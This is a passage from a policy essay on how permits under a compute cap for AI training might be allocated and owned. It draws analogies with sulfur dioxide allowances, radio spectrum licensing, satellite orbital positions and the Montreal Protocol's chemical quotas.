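Buyers already paid $4,000 above cost for each chip-year before the cap, and the cap adds another $11,000, or $11 billion a year across a million chip-years. If governments repealed the cap, the $11,000 would disappear, but the $4,000 would remain until factories caught up with demand.

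Half of the chips are now idle, so their owners compete to rent them to permit holders. This competition could push the price of using a chip back down to $10,000, or lower while so many machines stand unused. Buyers are still willing to pay $25,000 for a chip and a permit together, so if chips rent for $10,000, a permit would sell for about $15,000. Permit holders would then collect both the $11,000 that the cap created and the $4,000 that chip owners used to earn from the older shortage.

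How the authority allocates permits therefore determines who gets the whole $15,000. If it auctions them, the money is public. Christoph suggests using auction revenue to pay for auditing and evaluation in countries that lack the capacity for it. If the authority gives permits to established companies for free, those companies can keep the money or sell the permits.

### Owning a chip and having permission to use it

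The artifact argument removes one reason to share permits equally, so companies with large stocks of chips might welcome it. They would probably prefer grandfathering. But if nobody owned the permits before the rule, these companies didn't either. Owning chips doesn't give a company permission to use them, just as owning a car doesn't give someone a license to drive it.

The United States made this distinction in 1990, when Congress capped power stations' emissions of sulfur dioxide, a cause of acid rain. Under the U.S. Code's *Acid Deposition Control*, one allowance authorizes the emission of one ton. The U.S. Code's *Sulfur dioxide allowance program for existing and new units* describes an allowance as a "limited authorization" that "does not constitute a property right", and preserves the government's power to limit or end it. The rules also separated allowances from power stations. An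 old generating unit could close without losing its yearly allocation, while a new unit that started up after 2000 generally received no allowances and had to buy them.

Even so, existing power stations received most allowances free of charge, and plants in Illinois, Indiana and Ohio shared an extra 200,000 a year from 1995 to 1999. It is hard to find a principle of ownership that singles out those three states. Joskow and Schmalensee expect politics to strongly influence allocation whenever legislation creates "valuable property rights". Congress rejected that term, but the two positions need not conflict. People could buy, sell and save allowances much like other property, but they couldn't count on compensation if the government took them back.

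An authority that caps compute would have good reason to copy this arrangement. Because algorithms keep improving, a cap that is safe this year may be too loose in three years. If the authority had to compensate permit holders at market value, withdrawing 100,000 permits would cost $1.5 billion a year at the prices in the example, and the authority might well leave the cap alone.

Chip owners have a better complaint about the machines they can no longer use. Suppose a company with a hundred chips made $400,000 a year above its costs before the cap, and now gets free permits for fifty of them. It earns $1.25 million a year from those fifty but still has to pay roughly $1 million for all hundred, so its surplus falls to about $250,000. In practice the fall would be somewhat smaller, because idle chips use little electricity. A few years later, when the spare chips have worn out and the company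 no longer has to pay for them, its surplus rises to $750,000. Free permits therefore compensate the company too little at first and then far too much for as long as the scheme lasts. A single payment for the idle chips would match its loss more closely.

### Reich's case for secure permits

Reich, a law professor at Yale, worried that more and more Americans depended on licences, contracts and benefits that the government could withdraw. One of his examples is a one-armed newsdealer who lost his job of 26 years at a kiosk because he couldn't keep his licence. Reich thought that people should eventually have a right to the kinds of government benefit most closely tied to their livelihood and standing.

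Reich argued that the rules for any kind of property should depend on its purpose, and that its origin matters little. He was answering the objection that a government can attach whatever conditions it likes to something it created. Ordinary property comes from governments too, he replied. Land titles in America go back to grants from the kings of England and Spain, or from later authorities that took the land by conquest. If being created by law made a claim insecure, homeowners' claims would also be insecure.

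The commons argument still fails. Kings created the titles to American land, but the land was already there, so anyone who thinks it belonged to humanity in common can say so without mentioning titles. Nothing comparable existed before compute permits. But Reich's point does limit what the artifact argument can prove. We can't conclude from a rule having created the permits who should get them or how easily the authority should be able to take them away. People who favour grandfathering or auctions still have to give reasons for their choice.

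How far Reich's concern applies to compute depends on who holds the permits. It matters little for a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars, but a small research group that loses its allocation halfway through a project is more like the newsdealer. The US Supreme Court adopted part of Reich's thinking in *Goldberg v. Kelly*, which required states to offer welfare recipients a hearing in person before cutting off their benefits (Resnik, 2020). According to *A New New Property*, an article in the *Columbia Law Review*, recipients never gained the security that landowners have, and procedural rights did little for people on low incomes. As a similar compromise, a compute authority could promise a fair hearing before it revokes a permit without promising that the holder will keep it.

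In practice, permits may become property whatever the law calls them. Eagle's *The Perils of Regulatory Property in Land Use Regulation* uses "regulatory property" to mean a right that is valuable because the government forbids competitors to do the same thing, and that is protected as property in law or in fact. By 1961, New York's taxi medallions had been scarce for 24 years, and banks would lend up to $13,000 against one. Cancelling them would have hurt lenders as well as cab owners. An authority that wants to be able to tighten a compute cap would be wise to issue one-year permits from the start, before anyone borrows against them.

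### Commons that people build

Even if compute is not a natural commons, people can create a commons in it. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) surveys attempts to do this. Compute is a difficult case because owners can easily measure it and refuse access, so it stays private unless somebody deliberately pools it. European governments have pooled compute through EuroHPC, a joint organization that runs publicly owned supercomputers and has offered European users capacity for AI training since a 2024 reform. Researchers in the BigScience collaboration used a publicly funded supercomputer to build BLOOM, a language model with 176 billion parameters.

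Claims to a commons of this kind come from membership and contribution. The economist Elinor Ostrom studied fisheries, forests and irrigation systems that communities had managed successfully for a long time. She found that these communities tended to have clear rules about who belonged, and to tie what members took to what they contributed. Farmers who dig a canal together can divide the water equally or according to how much each dug. They don't owe any of it to people in the next valley just because those people are human. If the water came from a lake that nobody made, the people in the next valley would have a much stronger claim to a share.

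Governments could likewise agree to pool all compute permits and give each country a share based on its population, without having to show that nature had supplied the compute. But the shares would exist because governments had agreed to them. Agarwal and Narain complained that richer countries were using up an atmosphere to which people in other countries already had an equal claim. A country outside the treaty couldn't make the same complaint about compute, because its people would have no claim that came before the agreement.

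A commons in Garrido-Merchán's sense requires a community to govern the resource under its own rules, so sharing permits equally would not be enough to create one either. He calls the National AI Research Resource, an American scheme for giving researchers access to compute, a "quasi-commons" because administrators decide who is eligible and how much they get. By this standard, a treaty body could give everyone an identical permit without creating a commons, while a few universities that bought a cluster of chips and ran it together might have one.

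## Radio spectrum: a natural resource or a set of rules about transmitters

A government that licenses radio stations grants legal permissions, much as a compute authority would. But two stations can disrupt each other's broadcasts with or without licences, so radio falls between the atmosphere and a compute budget. Lawyers and economists have argued for decades about whether a radio licence is a share of anything and, if so, of what.

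### How one signal spoils another

A radio transmitter sends out electromagnetic waves. Their frequency, measured in hertz, is the number of waves per second, so a station at 99.5 megahertz (MHz) produces 99.5 million waves a second. The radio spectrum is the range of frequencies that can usefully carry signals. A receiver picks out one frequency, so many stations can broadcast in the same city at once.

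Two nearby stations can interfere with each other when they use the same frequency, or frequencies that are too close together. Werbach (2003), in *Supercommons*, explains that the waves pass through one another and carry on, but a receiver may be unable to tell them apart. Yoo (2012), in *Beyond Coase*, compares interference to a cocktail party, where each conversation is noise to all the other guests. People talk louder and more slowly to make themselves understood, which makes things worse for everyone else, and with enough guests nobody can follow any conversation.

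The mathematician Claude Shannon worked out the limit in the 1940s. If B is the width of a band of frequencies in hertz, S the strength of the signal and N the strength of the noise, the most information the band can carry without errors, in bits per second, is

C = B × log₂(1 + S/N).

If a band is 1 MHz wide and the signal is fifteen times as strong as the noise, the data rate is limited to 4 million bits per second. If a neighbour's transmitter makes the noise five times as strong, the signal is only three times as strong as the noise, and the limit falls to 2 million. The first user could get the old speed back by transmitting with five times the power, but this would add to the neighbour's noise.

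### American radio before and after 1927

The United States has required radio licences since 1912, but at first the government couldn't refuse them. The U.S. Supreme Court recounted what followed in *National Broadcasting Co. v. United States* (1943). The first standard broadcast stations opened in 1921, and within two years there were several hundred, all sharing two frequencies. The Secretary of Commerce, Herbert Hoover, then gave broadcasters 96 channels. By November 1925, nearly 600 stations had filled all of them, and 175 more applicants were waiting.

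Hoover tried to make room for every station by limiting their power and hours. But one court held in 1923 that he could not deny a station a licence on the grounds that it would interfere with others, and another held in 1926 that he could not control frequency, power or hours either. In July 1926 he gave up and asked the stations to regulate themselves. Almost 200 new ones went on the air over the next seven and a half months, using whatever frequencies they liked, while existing stations switched channels and turned up their power. "With everybody on the air, nobody could be heard," the Court wrote. Those months were close to a real-life repeal test, and stations still conflicted with each other without enforceable limits.

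In February 1927, Congress passed the Radio Act, which created a commission that could reject licence applications. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) took over this role in 1934. A licence let its holder use a channel for a limited time, but not own it.

In the 1943 case, the National Broadcasting Company challenged FCC rules that limited networks' power over local stations. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the rules, reasoning that there was a "fixed natural limitation" on how many stations could operate without interference, so somebody had to choose among applicants, and that the FCC could consider the public interest when it chose. In *Red Lion* (1969), the Court used scarcity to justify controls on what stations broadcast. A station had carried an attack on the journalist Fred Cook, and the FCC told it to give him time to reply. The Court sided with the FCC, holding that scarcity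 allowed the government to treat licensees as proxies for the whole community.

The limit was less fixed than the Court suggested. There were 96 channels between 550 and 1,500 kilohertz because officials had spaced them 10 kilohertz apart. Spacing them 5 kilohertz apart would have produced 191, though the receivers of the time would probably have struggled to separate them. Physics made some limit unavoidable, but not a limit of 96, and the need for a limit didn't mean that a government agency should choose who got the channels.

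### A resource held for the public

Ryan, in *Treating the Wireless Spectrum as a Natural Resource* (2005), argues that spectrum is part of nature and that governments should manage it as they manage forests and fisheries. Much of his evidence is how officials describe and classify it. A draft report for the European Parliament described it as a vital and scarce natural resource, the Czech government said that it belonged to the state, and Ireland managed it in the same department as its other natural resources. The treaty of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, describes radio frequencies as a limited natural resource, but the ITU has also published documents that describe them as inexhaustible.

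Both descriptions can be true. Ryan points out that a frequency is in the same condition after use as before. It is like a parking space, which holds only one car at a time but is unchanged when the car leaves. A station that has broadcast for fifty years has left no less spectrum for its successors, so spectrum has no equivalent of the excess that Pierrehumbert calculated from North America's past emissions.

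Ryan thinks governments still waste spectrum when they keep the public off channels that nobody is using. He regards such channels as consumed, like an empty mine. His remedy draws on the public trust doctrine, the legal principle that a government holds certain resources for its citizens and must protect their access to them.

Agreement among officials is weak evidence, since a ministry that wants to control something has a reason to call it a national treasure. The better argument for Ryan's classification is that nobody made the physical laws that govern radio waves, and those laws limit how many people can transmit at once with the equipment available. This makes it plausible that the opportunity to transmit belongs to everyone, but, as with the atmosphere, it doesn't establish what each person should get.

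### Ordinary scarcity and property rights

The economist Ronald Coase thought the Supreme Court had misunderstood scarcity. *Radio Spectrum and the Disruptive Clarity of Ronald Coase* (Hazlett, Porter and Smith, 2011) sets out the argument of his 1959 article on the FCC. Land and labour are scarce too, Coase observed, but governments don't hold hearings to decide who may use each field. If one person could plant a crop, another could build a house over it and a third could knock the house down to park cars, the result would be chaos, because nobody would have a right to exclude the others. Coase thought the chaos of 1926 had the same cause.

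Coase therefore proposed that the government define rights to transmit, sell them and let the buyers trade. A station suffering from interference could pay its neighbour to reduce power, or the neighbour could pay the station to put up with it. The aim would be to get the most value from radio, even if some interference remained. After Coase presented these ideas, the first question he got from an FCC commissioner was "Is this all a big joke?", according to Benjamin's *Spectrum Abundance and the Choice Between Private and Public Control* (2003).

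Governments later adopted Coase's proposal to sell licences, but his proposal to treat spectrum as property has proved more difficult. Yoo argues that Coase underestimated how complicated interference is. AM radio signals can bounce off the upper atmosphere at night and disrupt reception hundreds of miles away. In London, a Wi-Fi link to Speakers' Corner in Hyde Park failed whenever a double-decker bus stopped at a nearby traffic light, because the bus reflected the signal so that the waves cancelled out. The boundaries of a right to transmit are therefore harder to define than those of land, since they can shift with something as ordinary as traffic.

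For the question of fair shares, Coase's most useful step was to separate how people use a frequency from who profits by it. The Supreme Court had reasoned that the government must choose the users because there isn't enough spectrum for everyone. Coase showed that a market could choose them instead. But someone who believes that the airwaves belong to everybody can accept this and still ask for an equal share of the proceeds, as Steiner does with land and ore. Coase's case for prices doesn't refute that claim, because it addresses how to put frequencies to good use, not who should receive the money.

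### Is there any such thing as spectrum?

Werbach thinks that the spectrum both sides are arguing about does not exist. There are only transmitters, receivers and the waves that pass between them. Frequency is a property of the waves, so creating rights in frequencies is like creating rights in weights instead of in the cars and books that have them. Coase had made a similar comparison. He wrote that nobody thinks it necessary to share out the notes of the musical scale, and that the FCC really gives out the right to use a piece of equipment in a certain way.

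If interference happens in receivers, it also isn't obvious who causes it. Suppose company A runs a mobile phone network, and company B sets up a wireless link nearby on adjacent frequencies. A's customers start losing calls. We could blame B's signal, or say that A should have bought phones that could filter it out. Society may decide to protect A, but Werbach argues that this is a choice about which activity to favour. He would let anyone transmit anywhere, in any way, and hold them liable for the harm they do under rules like those for accidents.

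Werbach also rejects the comparison with a meadow, where every sheep eats some of the grass, because in some networks each device passes on messages for the others, so a new device adds capacity as well as using it. He admits that nobody knew whether capacity could keep pace with the number of users. Benjamin is more doubtful, arguing that when enough signals overlap, even the best receiver can't find the right one, and that even when fewer overlap, a good enough receiver may cost too much. Yoo adds that each person's capacity shrinks towards zero as a wireless network becomes more crowded.

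Werbach is right that spectrum isn't a substance, but the commons argument doesn't require one, and absorptive capacity isn't a substance either. Both look like a commons because one person's use can harm another's prospects before any law governs that use, as happened among radio stations in 1926.

### Empty channels and open bands

How much radio use the spectrum can support depends heavily on equipment and rules. In American television, for example, the FCC gave each channel 6 MHz and left many channels unused, because television sets of the 1940s could lose the picture if another broadcast was too close in frequency. If sets need an empty channel between any two stations, a city with twelve channels can have only six stations. If manufacturers build sets that can separate neighbouring channels, the same city can have twelve stations under the same laws of physics.

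Television sets did improve, but the channels stayed unused. Werbach's *The Wasteland* (2011) describes these gaps, known as white spaces, as a relic of old rules. Leaving them empty had been a sensible precaution, but once better devices could use them without disturbing viewers, part of the shortage existed only because of the law. A limit that began as a physical one can therefore come to include a shortage created by regulation, and that shortage can be large. A survey that Werbach cited in 2003 found that about two-thirds of the most desirable frequencies in a dense urban area were available for sharing, even at peak hours.

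In unlicensed bands, the FCC lets anybody use approved devices without a licence. It has set aside such bands since at least 1938, and in 1985 it relaxed the rules for spread-spectrum equipment, which sends a weaker signal across a wider band. In the example above, before the neighbour arrived, spreading the signal across 2 MHz instead of one would have kept the speed at 4 million bits per second with 60% less power. The power in each megahertz would have fallen by 80%, so other users would have faced much less noise. Wi-Fi and cordless phones developed in these bands. The FCC still limits how powerful the devices can be, but no user has to obtain a share from anyone else.

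The FCC decided in 2008 to open the white spaces to unlicensed devices and settled more of the details in 2010. Werbach approved, but Hazlett complained in *Tragedy TV* (2011) that eight years of rule-making had not produced any approved devices. The 49 television channels took up 294 MHz, which he valued at $107 billion at 2008 auction prices, while cable and satellite could carry the programmes cheaply. He wanted to give companies exclusive rights to the white spaces so that they could pay broadcasters to move and then use the whole band. He argued that if anyone could use the white spaces, nobody would have enough to gain from making that deal.

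Hazlett and Werbach disagree about the remedy, but both think the rules kept valuable frequencies idle. Werbach estimates that the usable spectrum was five thousand times as wide in 2003 as in 1927, which complicates the premise that nobody made the resource. The higher frequencies had always been possible, though, and oil is still natural even when it takes engineers to reach it. Still, anyone demanding an equal share of the airwaves in 1927 would have been asking for a share of only a tiny part of what engineers later made available.

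### Hearings, lotteries and auctions

For decades the government gave licences away to the applicants it judged most deserving, after comparative hearings where would-be broadcasters presented evidence about themselves and their programmes. Winners could later sell their stations, licence included, and Benjamin notes that more than half of all broadcast licences had changed hands at least once. The public was paid nothing for the licence, so the first holder could keep the scarcity rent when selling it, as New York's taxi owners did.

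In 1977 two FCC commissioners gave lotteries almost no chance of replacing hearings, but lotteries began in 1981. According to the Fraser Institute's *Applied Transaction Cost Economics* (2023), they took some of the politics out of licensing, but applicants still had to fill in piles of paperwork to show that they would serve the public interest. Congress authorized auctions in 1993, and the first, in July 1994, raised $617 million from ten licences for paging services. By the end of 2008, the FCC had held 73 auctions and collected $52.6 billion. When Congress made auctions the general rule in 1997, it exempted the first digital television licences, which replaced the analogue ones that stations already held. Yoo lists public safety and noncommercial educational stations among the other exceptions.

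None of these methods gives each person an equal share. A lottery gives equal chances, but only to those who apply. Auction money goes to the government, which could divide it equally. The $52.6 billion would have come to roughly $170 per American over fourteen years.

The Court in *Red Lion* did consider something closer to equal shares. It said the government could have made people take turns on each frequency, with everyone who wanted to broadcast getting part of the day or week. It also said the government could have divided the time among only some of the applicants. The Court was describing what the Constitution would allow, not what anyone was owed. If every resident of a city with twenty stations and a million people took an equal turn, each would get about twelve seconds a week, which is too little to be useful.

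American law has mostly pursued equality among listeners instead. The Communications Act requires the FCC to distribute radio service fairly among states and communities, and *Red Lion* puts the rights of viewers and listeners above those of broadcasters. This works because a million people can hear the same programme as easily as ten can, so they can all benefit from a channel without dividing it. Unlicensed bands offer another kind of equality, in which everyone has the same permission to transmit but nobody is guaranteed a set amount of use. This is close to the rule Moellendorf considered for the air, that anyone may use it as long as they don't exclude others.

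### From airwaves to compute

Radio shows that a conflict can be older than the rule that manages it, even if the rule creates what people buy and sell. Stations jammed each other before 1927, but an exclusive right to broadcast on a given frequency, from a given place, at a given power, did not exist until officials wrote one. The fact that a regulator invented the unit is therefore not enough reason to dismiss every claim to a compute permit. It also matters whether compute users were already interfering with each other.

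AI companies' uses of compute mostly don't interfere with one another, since one company's training run doesn't slow down another's chips. Their data centres may strain a shared power grid, where Yoo finds the same kind of dependence between users as in radio. But an aluminium smelter would strain the grid too, so the remedy would be to manage the grid rather than ration compute.

The equality among radio listeners applies only partly to computing permits. If a laboratory uses its permits to discover a drug, everyone can benefit from the discovery without dividing the permits. But each chatbot answer uses computing power that could have been used to answer someone else.

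Broadcasters whose signals interfere with each other have a selfish reason to want a rule, because it gives each of them a clearer signal. Two laboratories training models get no similar benefit from a compute cap, unless each fears what the other is building.

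## Satellite orbits: equal access to places that rules help to define

Like a radio station, a communications satellite needs a frequency, but it also needs a position in orbit. The most sought-after positions are on a single ring above the equator. Governments have written a form of equal access to this ring into a treaty, but the number of positions on it depends on how close together they decide satellites may be.

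### How many places the ring has

The higher a satellite flies, the longer it takes to circle the earth. At about 35,800 kilometres, one circuit takes as long as one rotation of the earth, so a satellite at that height above the equator stays over the same spot. This is the geostationary orbit. A dish on the ground has to be aimed only once, and one satellite can cover about a third of the planet.

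*Slicing the Geostationary Pie* (Macauley and Portney, 1984) gives two reasons for keeping geostationary satellites apart. The sun and moon pull them slightly off position, so the FCC required a gap of a tenth of a degree, or 47 miles, to prevent collisions. Preventing interference requires a much bigger gap. A dish receives signals from a patch of sky, so if neighbouring satellites use the same frequency, a dish aimed at one also picks up the other. Satellites that use different frequencies, or serve different parts of the world, can sit closer together.

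If satellites on the same frequency must be s degrees apart, a full circle has room for 360/s of them. That gives 90 places at 4 degrees and 180 at 2 degrees. If satellites only had to avoid collisions, there would be room for 3,600.

The United States made roughly the first of these changes in August 1983, when the FCC halved its minimum spacing to about 800 miles, or roughly two degrees. It was responding to a surge in requests for positions. The 1972 federal Open Skies policy had let new companies launch satellites for domestic use, and *From "Open Skies" to Traffic Jams in 12 GHz* (Hazlett, Guo and Honig, 2023) describes how cheap satellite links then made national cable television networks possible. The FCC counts positions between 53 and 141 degrees west as suitable for serving the mainland United States. That stretch has room for 23 satellites at 4 degrees and 45 at 2 degrees, and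 Canada and Latin America want many of the same positions. By 1984 about seventy applications were waiting, more than even the new spacing could accommodate. The FCC kept a two-degree rule when it rewrote its satellite regulations in *Space Modernization for the 21st Century* (2026).

If satellites are spaced more closely, operators need more precise dishes or have to put up with more noise. Macauley and Portney thought that if companies had to pay for their positions, engineers would find ways to fit more satellites in. The FCC could also have made room by giving satellites more frequencies. *Satellite Power System (SPS) International Agreements* (Grove 1978), a study for the US Department of Energy, cites estimates of the ring's capacity from 180 to 1,800 satellites. Grove thought "natural resources" was a somewhat unfortunate phrase for orbital positions, compared with copper or iron ore,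 but accepted that it conveyed how limited the positions were.

The spacing rule still manages a conflict it didn't create. There would be only one geostationary ring even without the rule. Macauley and Portney expected that without defined rights, companies would launch too many satellites and transmit more and more to drown out their neighbours, much as American broadcasters did in 1926.

### The equatorial countries' claim

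In December 1976, delegations from eight countries on the equator, including Brazil, Colombia, Indonesia and Kenya, met in Bogota and claimed parts of the geostationary orbit as national territory. Their *Declaration of the First Meeting of Equatorial Countries* (1976), usually called the Bogota Declaration, argued that the orbit exists only because of the earth's gravity and is therefore a physical fact about the planet, not part of outer space. It also called the orbit a scarce natural resource, and United Nations resolutions gave states permanent sovereignty over their natural resources. The countries concluded that each of them owned the segment above its territory, and that anyone who wanted to keep a satellite there needed its permission. The segments above the open sea would be the common heritage of mankind.

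Other governments overwhelmingly rejected the claim. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids states to appropriate outer space by claiming sovereignty, occupying it or any other means. The delegations replied, correctly, that the treaty didn't define outer space, and argued that it therefore didn't cover the orbit. But satellites had been passing over other countries since 1957, and Cahill, in *Give Me My Space*, notes that customary law had come to treat them as outside the jurisdiction of the country below. Grove found the claim legally and scientifically untenable. According to Galeriu (2018), in *"Paper Satellites" and the Free Use of Outer Space*, the United Nations committee on outer space settled the matter in 2000 by endorsing the view that the orbit is part of outer space. But Colombia's constitution still lists a segment of the orbit as Colombian territory, according to *Orbits and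 the ITU*, a chapter on the law of space resources.

The argument from gravity is weak even without the treaty. Gravity also keeps the moon in orbit, but that doesn't make the moon part of Ecuador when it passes overhead. The pull on a satellite above Ecuador comes from the mass of the whole planet, including Canada and Russia, so if gravity justified a claim to the orbit, every country would have one. Equatorial countries also don't have to do anything to keep the orbit where it is, whereas Brazil has to preserve the Amazon.

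The delegations' stronger complaint was that the ban on ownership still let the few countries with rockets fill the orbit. The delegations called this a "technological partition" that amounted to national appropriation. Galeriu reports doubts about whether they really wanted property rights or were putting political pressure on the countries with rockets. Cahill credits the declaration with drawing attention to the countries that risked being shut out.

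Both sides in this dispute could describe the orbit as a natural resource, so that description didn't settle who should get the positions. The delegations pointed out that an international convention of 1973 had already called it one. The convention called for equitable access, but the delegations inferred that the resource belonged to whoever lived underneath.

### First come, first served or a reserved place

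The ITU coordinates countries' use of frequencies and orbits. Article 44 of its constitution, as Galeriu quotes it, still calls frequencies and their associated orbits "limited natural resources". Members must use them efficiently so that countries "may have equitable access", with allowance for what developing countries especially need and for where certain countries lie on the globe.

International agreements never define "equitable access." Cahill finds general agreement only that "equitable" doesn't mean "equal." Some lawyers argue that "access" assumes a country is able to reach the orbit, which would make the promise of little use to a country that can't afford a launch. *Orbits and the ITU* notes that the 1973 version expressly linked access to the technical facilities a country had.

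Governments have used two methods to put this principle into practice. For most satellites the rule is first come, first served. A government registers a position and frequency with the ITU, and later applicants must avoid interfering with that use. *Orbits and the ITU* finds that this exclusive use can last indefinitely, as long as the government actually keeps using the position. The rule treats countries equally in the sense that any of them may be first, but a country that couldn't build a satellite in 1976 had no real chance of being first. The ITU has acknowledged in its own resolutions that the method "restricts and sometimes prevents access". The best argument for the method is that existing users spent a great deal of money expecting the ITU's rules to protect them.

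The other method reserves places in advance. At conferences in 1985 and 1988, governments agreed on a plan that gave every country at least one position, with frequencies and enough capacity to cover its territory. The plan guaranteed access to a specific position for twenty years. A country didn't have to show that it needed the position or could use it. Satellites already in orbit kept their places, but nobody received permanent priority. The plan comes close to equal division among states rather than people, so India, with 1.4 billion inhabitants, has the same basic guarantee as a small island state.

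Developing countries wanted a plan like this because they feared that the good positions would be gone by the time they could launch. The objection is that a reserved position can stay empty for years when someone else could use it. Leaving it empty saves nothing for later, as with a radio frequency. Unused compute permits would be less of a waste, because governments would be capping compute to limit its use.

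The powerful countries gave up less than the plan's wording suggests. The plan applied to "expansion" bands, while the conventional bands that most telecommunications satellites used were still assigned first come, first served. According to Cahill, the fixed-satellite services the plan covered had only one percent of the allocated spectrum. Governments accepted equal shares, but mainly in frequencies that mattered less to the countries that already had satellites in orbit.

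### Tonga and the paper satellites

Countries without satellites soon found that they too could claim orbital positions by filing first. In 1990 the Pacific kingdom of Tonga, with a population of about 100,000, filed for 16 geostationary positions, though it did not intend to launch any satellites. It obtained six the following year. Galeriu describes how Tongasat, a company set up by an American businessman to manage the positions, rented some to a Colorado firm and auctioned the rest for $2 million a year.

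Intelsat, which operated satellites for many governments, called this financial speculation. Colombia, which had claimed its own stretch of the orbit in 1976, accused Tongasat of violating the principle of equitable access. The ITU ordered a review of its procedures. Tonga hadn't explicitly broken the radio regulations, and Galeriu found no record of any penalty.

If every country is entitled to a position in orbit, Tonga could reasonably rent out its own, just as people with equal emission permits could sell their spare ones. But Tonga got its six positions by filing forms, at a time when the ITU charged nothing for the service, rather than by being allotted them as its fair share. Other latecomers had just as good a claim to the scarcity rent it collected.

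A paper satellite is one that exists only as a filing. Governments could hold a position for seven years without using it, so filing early cost them little and kept others out. The ITU introduced fees in 1999, and in 2009 it asked members to give up frequencies they weren't using. Governments and the ITU then removed 145 satellite networks from the register, 45% of those under investigation.

Removing a filing was difficult if a government insisted that its satellite was real. Iran reported that it was using a position at 26 degrees east, but the ITU's board had no proof that the satellite existed and suspected that a series of other satellites had been used in its place. France, which was next in line, argued that Iran had lost its place. The board was unwilling to contradict a sovereign state, so it kept Iran on the register and told Iran, France and Saudi Arabia to coordinate. After two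 more years, France had half of the frequencies and the other two countries had to share the rest.

So fewer orbital places were in use than the register listed. As with television's white spaces, part of the shortage came from the rules, which let governments hold places they weren't using. If a compute authority issued free permits based on planned data centres, applicants would probably submit plans for many that they might never build.

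### Even splits in low orbit

Satellites in lower orbits move across the sky, so a company needs many of them to keep one in view at all times. Their signals travel a shorter distance, which makes them better for internet calls and other uses where delay matters. Berry, Bustamante and colleagues (2022) report in *Spectrum Rights in Outer Space* that companies had applied to the FCC since 2016 to serve the American market with more than 70,000 satellites.

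Low-orbit satellites don't hold a fixed place on a ring that a regulator could assign. Two companies' satellites may interfere when they line up as seen from a receiver, and stop interfering moments later. The FCC tells the companies to agree on a solution. If they can't, its rules divide the spectrum equally between them.

Engineers express the noise in a receiver as a temperature, T. If another system raises it by more than 6%, so that

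ΔT/T > 0.06,

and the companies have no agreement, each of the n systems involved may use only 1/n of the band. The system that launched first chooses its part first. Once the interference falls below the threshold, they can all use the whole band again. The band from 10,700 to 12,700 MHz, for example, is 2,000 MHz wide. Two systems in conflict would get 1,000 MHz each, and four would get 500.

Berry and colleagues expect that losing half the band would probably stop either company from providing broadband. Both therefore have a strong reason to agree. As of 2022, nobody had invoked the rule against a new-generation constellation, but it could still influence negotiations because it determines what each company gets if they don't agree.

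Berry and colleagues object that the rule ignores who caused the interference and how much the spectrum is worth to each company. The rule also gives a system of 200 satellites the same share as one of 10,000, as SpaceX pointed out to the FCC. If a company with one rival could license its constellation as two separate systems, its share would rise from half to two-thirds.

The FCC kept the even split when it rewrote its rules in July 2026. The split applies among systems whose owners applied in the same round, and under the new rules a round takes place every year. Systems from later rounds have to protect earlier ones. Unless the companies agree otherwise, a later system may reduce an earlier one's data rate by no more than 3% and its availability by no more than 0.4 percentage points. Under the FCC's *Spectrum Sharing Rules for NGSO Fixed-Satellite Service Systems; Correction* (2025), this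 obligation ends ten years after the first approval in the later round, and systems from that round can then share equally with earlier ones. If the FCC first licenses a system from the 2027 round in 2028, systems from that round can share equally with earlier ones starting in 2038.

The new regulations also address paper satellites. A company that wants to be part of a round must post a $10 million bond, which shrinks as it launches satellites and reaches zero when 90% are in orbit. A company that stays out of the rounds avoids the bond but must operate compatibly with existing and future systems. The FCC had already imposed similar terms on some newcomers. Logos Space Services, which amended its application in March 2025, was allowed to use certain bands only if it coordinated with every present and future operator there.

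Rules also affect how much low-orbit systems can transmit in total. Until 2026, American limits on their power dated from the late 1990s, when regulators wanted to protect geostationary satellites from constellations that existed only as designs. The FCC replaced these limits in April with *Modernizing Spectrum Sharing for Satellite Broadband* (2026), having already given SpaceX and Amazon waivers. The FCC says the old limits effectively let a system use only one satellite at a time to serve a given area in a given band, where eight could work. Citing SpaceX and Amazon, it says the new rules could raise capacity by 100% to 700% with the same satellites in orbit. Both companies stand to benefit, so the upper figure may be optimistic, but even the lower one would double what customers can use.

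### What compute can borrow from orbits

Equal claims can make sense even when rules define the units, as with satellite orbits. The number of geostationary places depends on a spacing rule, and governments still reserved one for every country. Their agreement shows that they found the idea workable, though it doesn't prove that the arrangement was fair.

They reached that agreement under a treaty that called the resource natural, which was reasonable because no rule created the orbital ring or the interference on it. The FCC's even split comes closer to equal shares without a commons, since it applies only when companies can't agree and doesn't require anyone to own the sky. But it still settles a conflict over interference, and compute users mostly don't have that conflict.

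The latecomers' complaint applies to compute more easily. Countries without satellites feared that others would hold every good position by the time they were ready. A country that can't yet afford a large data centre could have the same fear about compute permits if the first holders may keep them for as long as they use them. The fear would be just as reasonable if the permits were entirely artificial, because it depends only on a fixed total and on early holders keeping what they have. One answer is to reserve a share for each country. Another is to let early holders' priority expire after ten years, as the FCC does in low orbit, which leaves fewer permits idle until latecomers are ready.

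## Quotas on manufactured goods: ozone-depleting chemicals and warships

Radio frequencies and orbits exist whether or not anyone uses them, but chips are manufactured, as are refrigerants and battleships. Governments have capped both refrigerants and battleships by treaty and divided the totals among countries. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, a July 2026 paper, cites both treaties. The refrigerants were destroying the ozone layer, while the battleships mainly threatened other countries, so comparing the two helps show how much a claim for equal shares depends on a natural resource being involved.

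### How chlorofluorocarbons thin the ozone layer

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are synthetic compounds of carbon, chlorine and fluorine. Manufacturers used them for decades in refrigerators, aerosol cans and foam because they don't burn and hardly react with anything. Since almost nothing near the ground breaks them down, they drift up to the ozone layer, which absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. There the light splits off chlorine atoms, and each atom starts a cycle:

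Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine takes an oxygen atom from a molecule of ozone (O₃), passes it to a free oxygen atom, and can then react with more ozone. One chlorine atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules this way. A thinner ozone layer lets more ultraviolet light reach the ground, where it causes skin cancer and cataracts.

### National limits based on past use

In 1987 governments agreed on *The Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*, which limits each country's production and consumption of these chemicals. A country's consumption is its production plus imports minus exports. Officials weight each chemical by how much ozone it destroys, so a kilogram of CFC-11 counts as 1 and a kilogram of CFC-115 as 0.6. Christoph's risk-weighted compute permits would work similarly, although chemists can estimate damage to ozone far better than anyone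 can estimate the danger of a training run.

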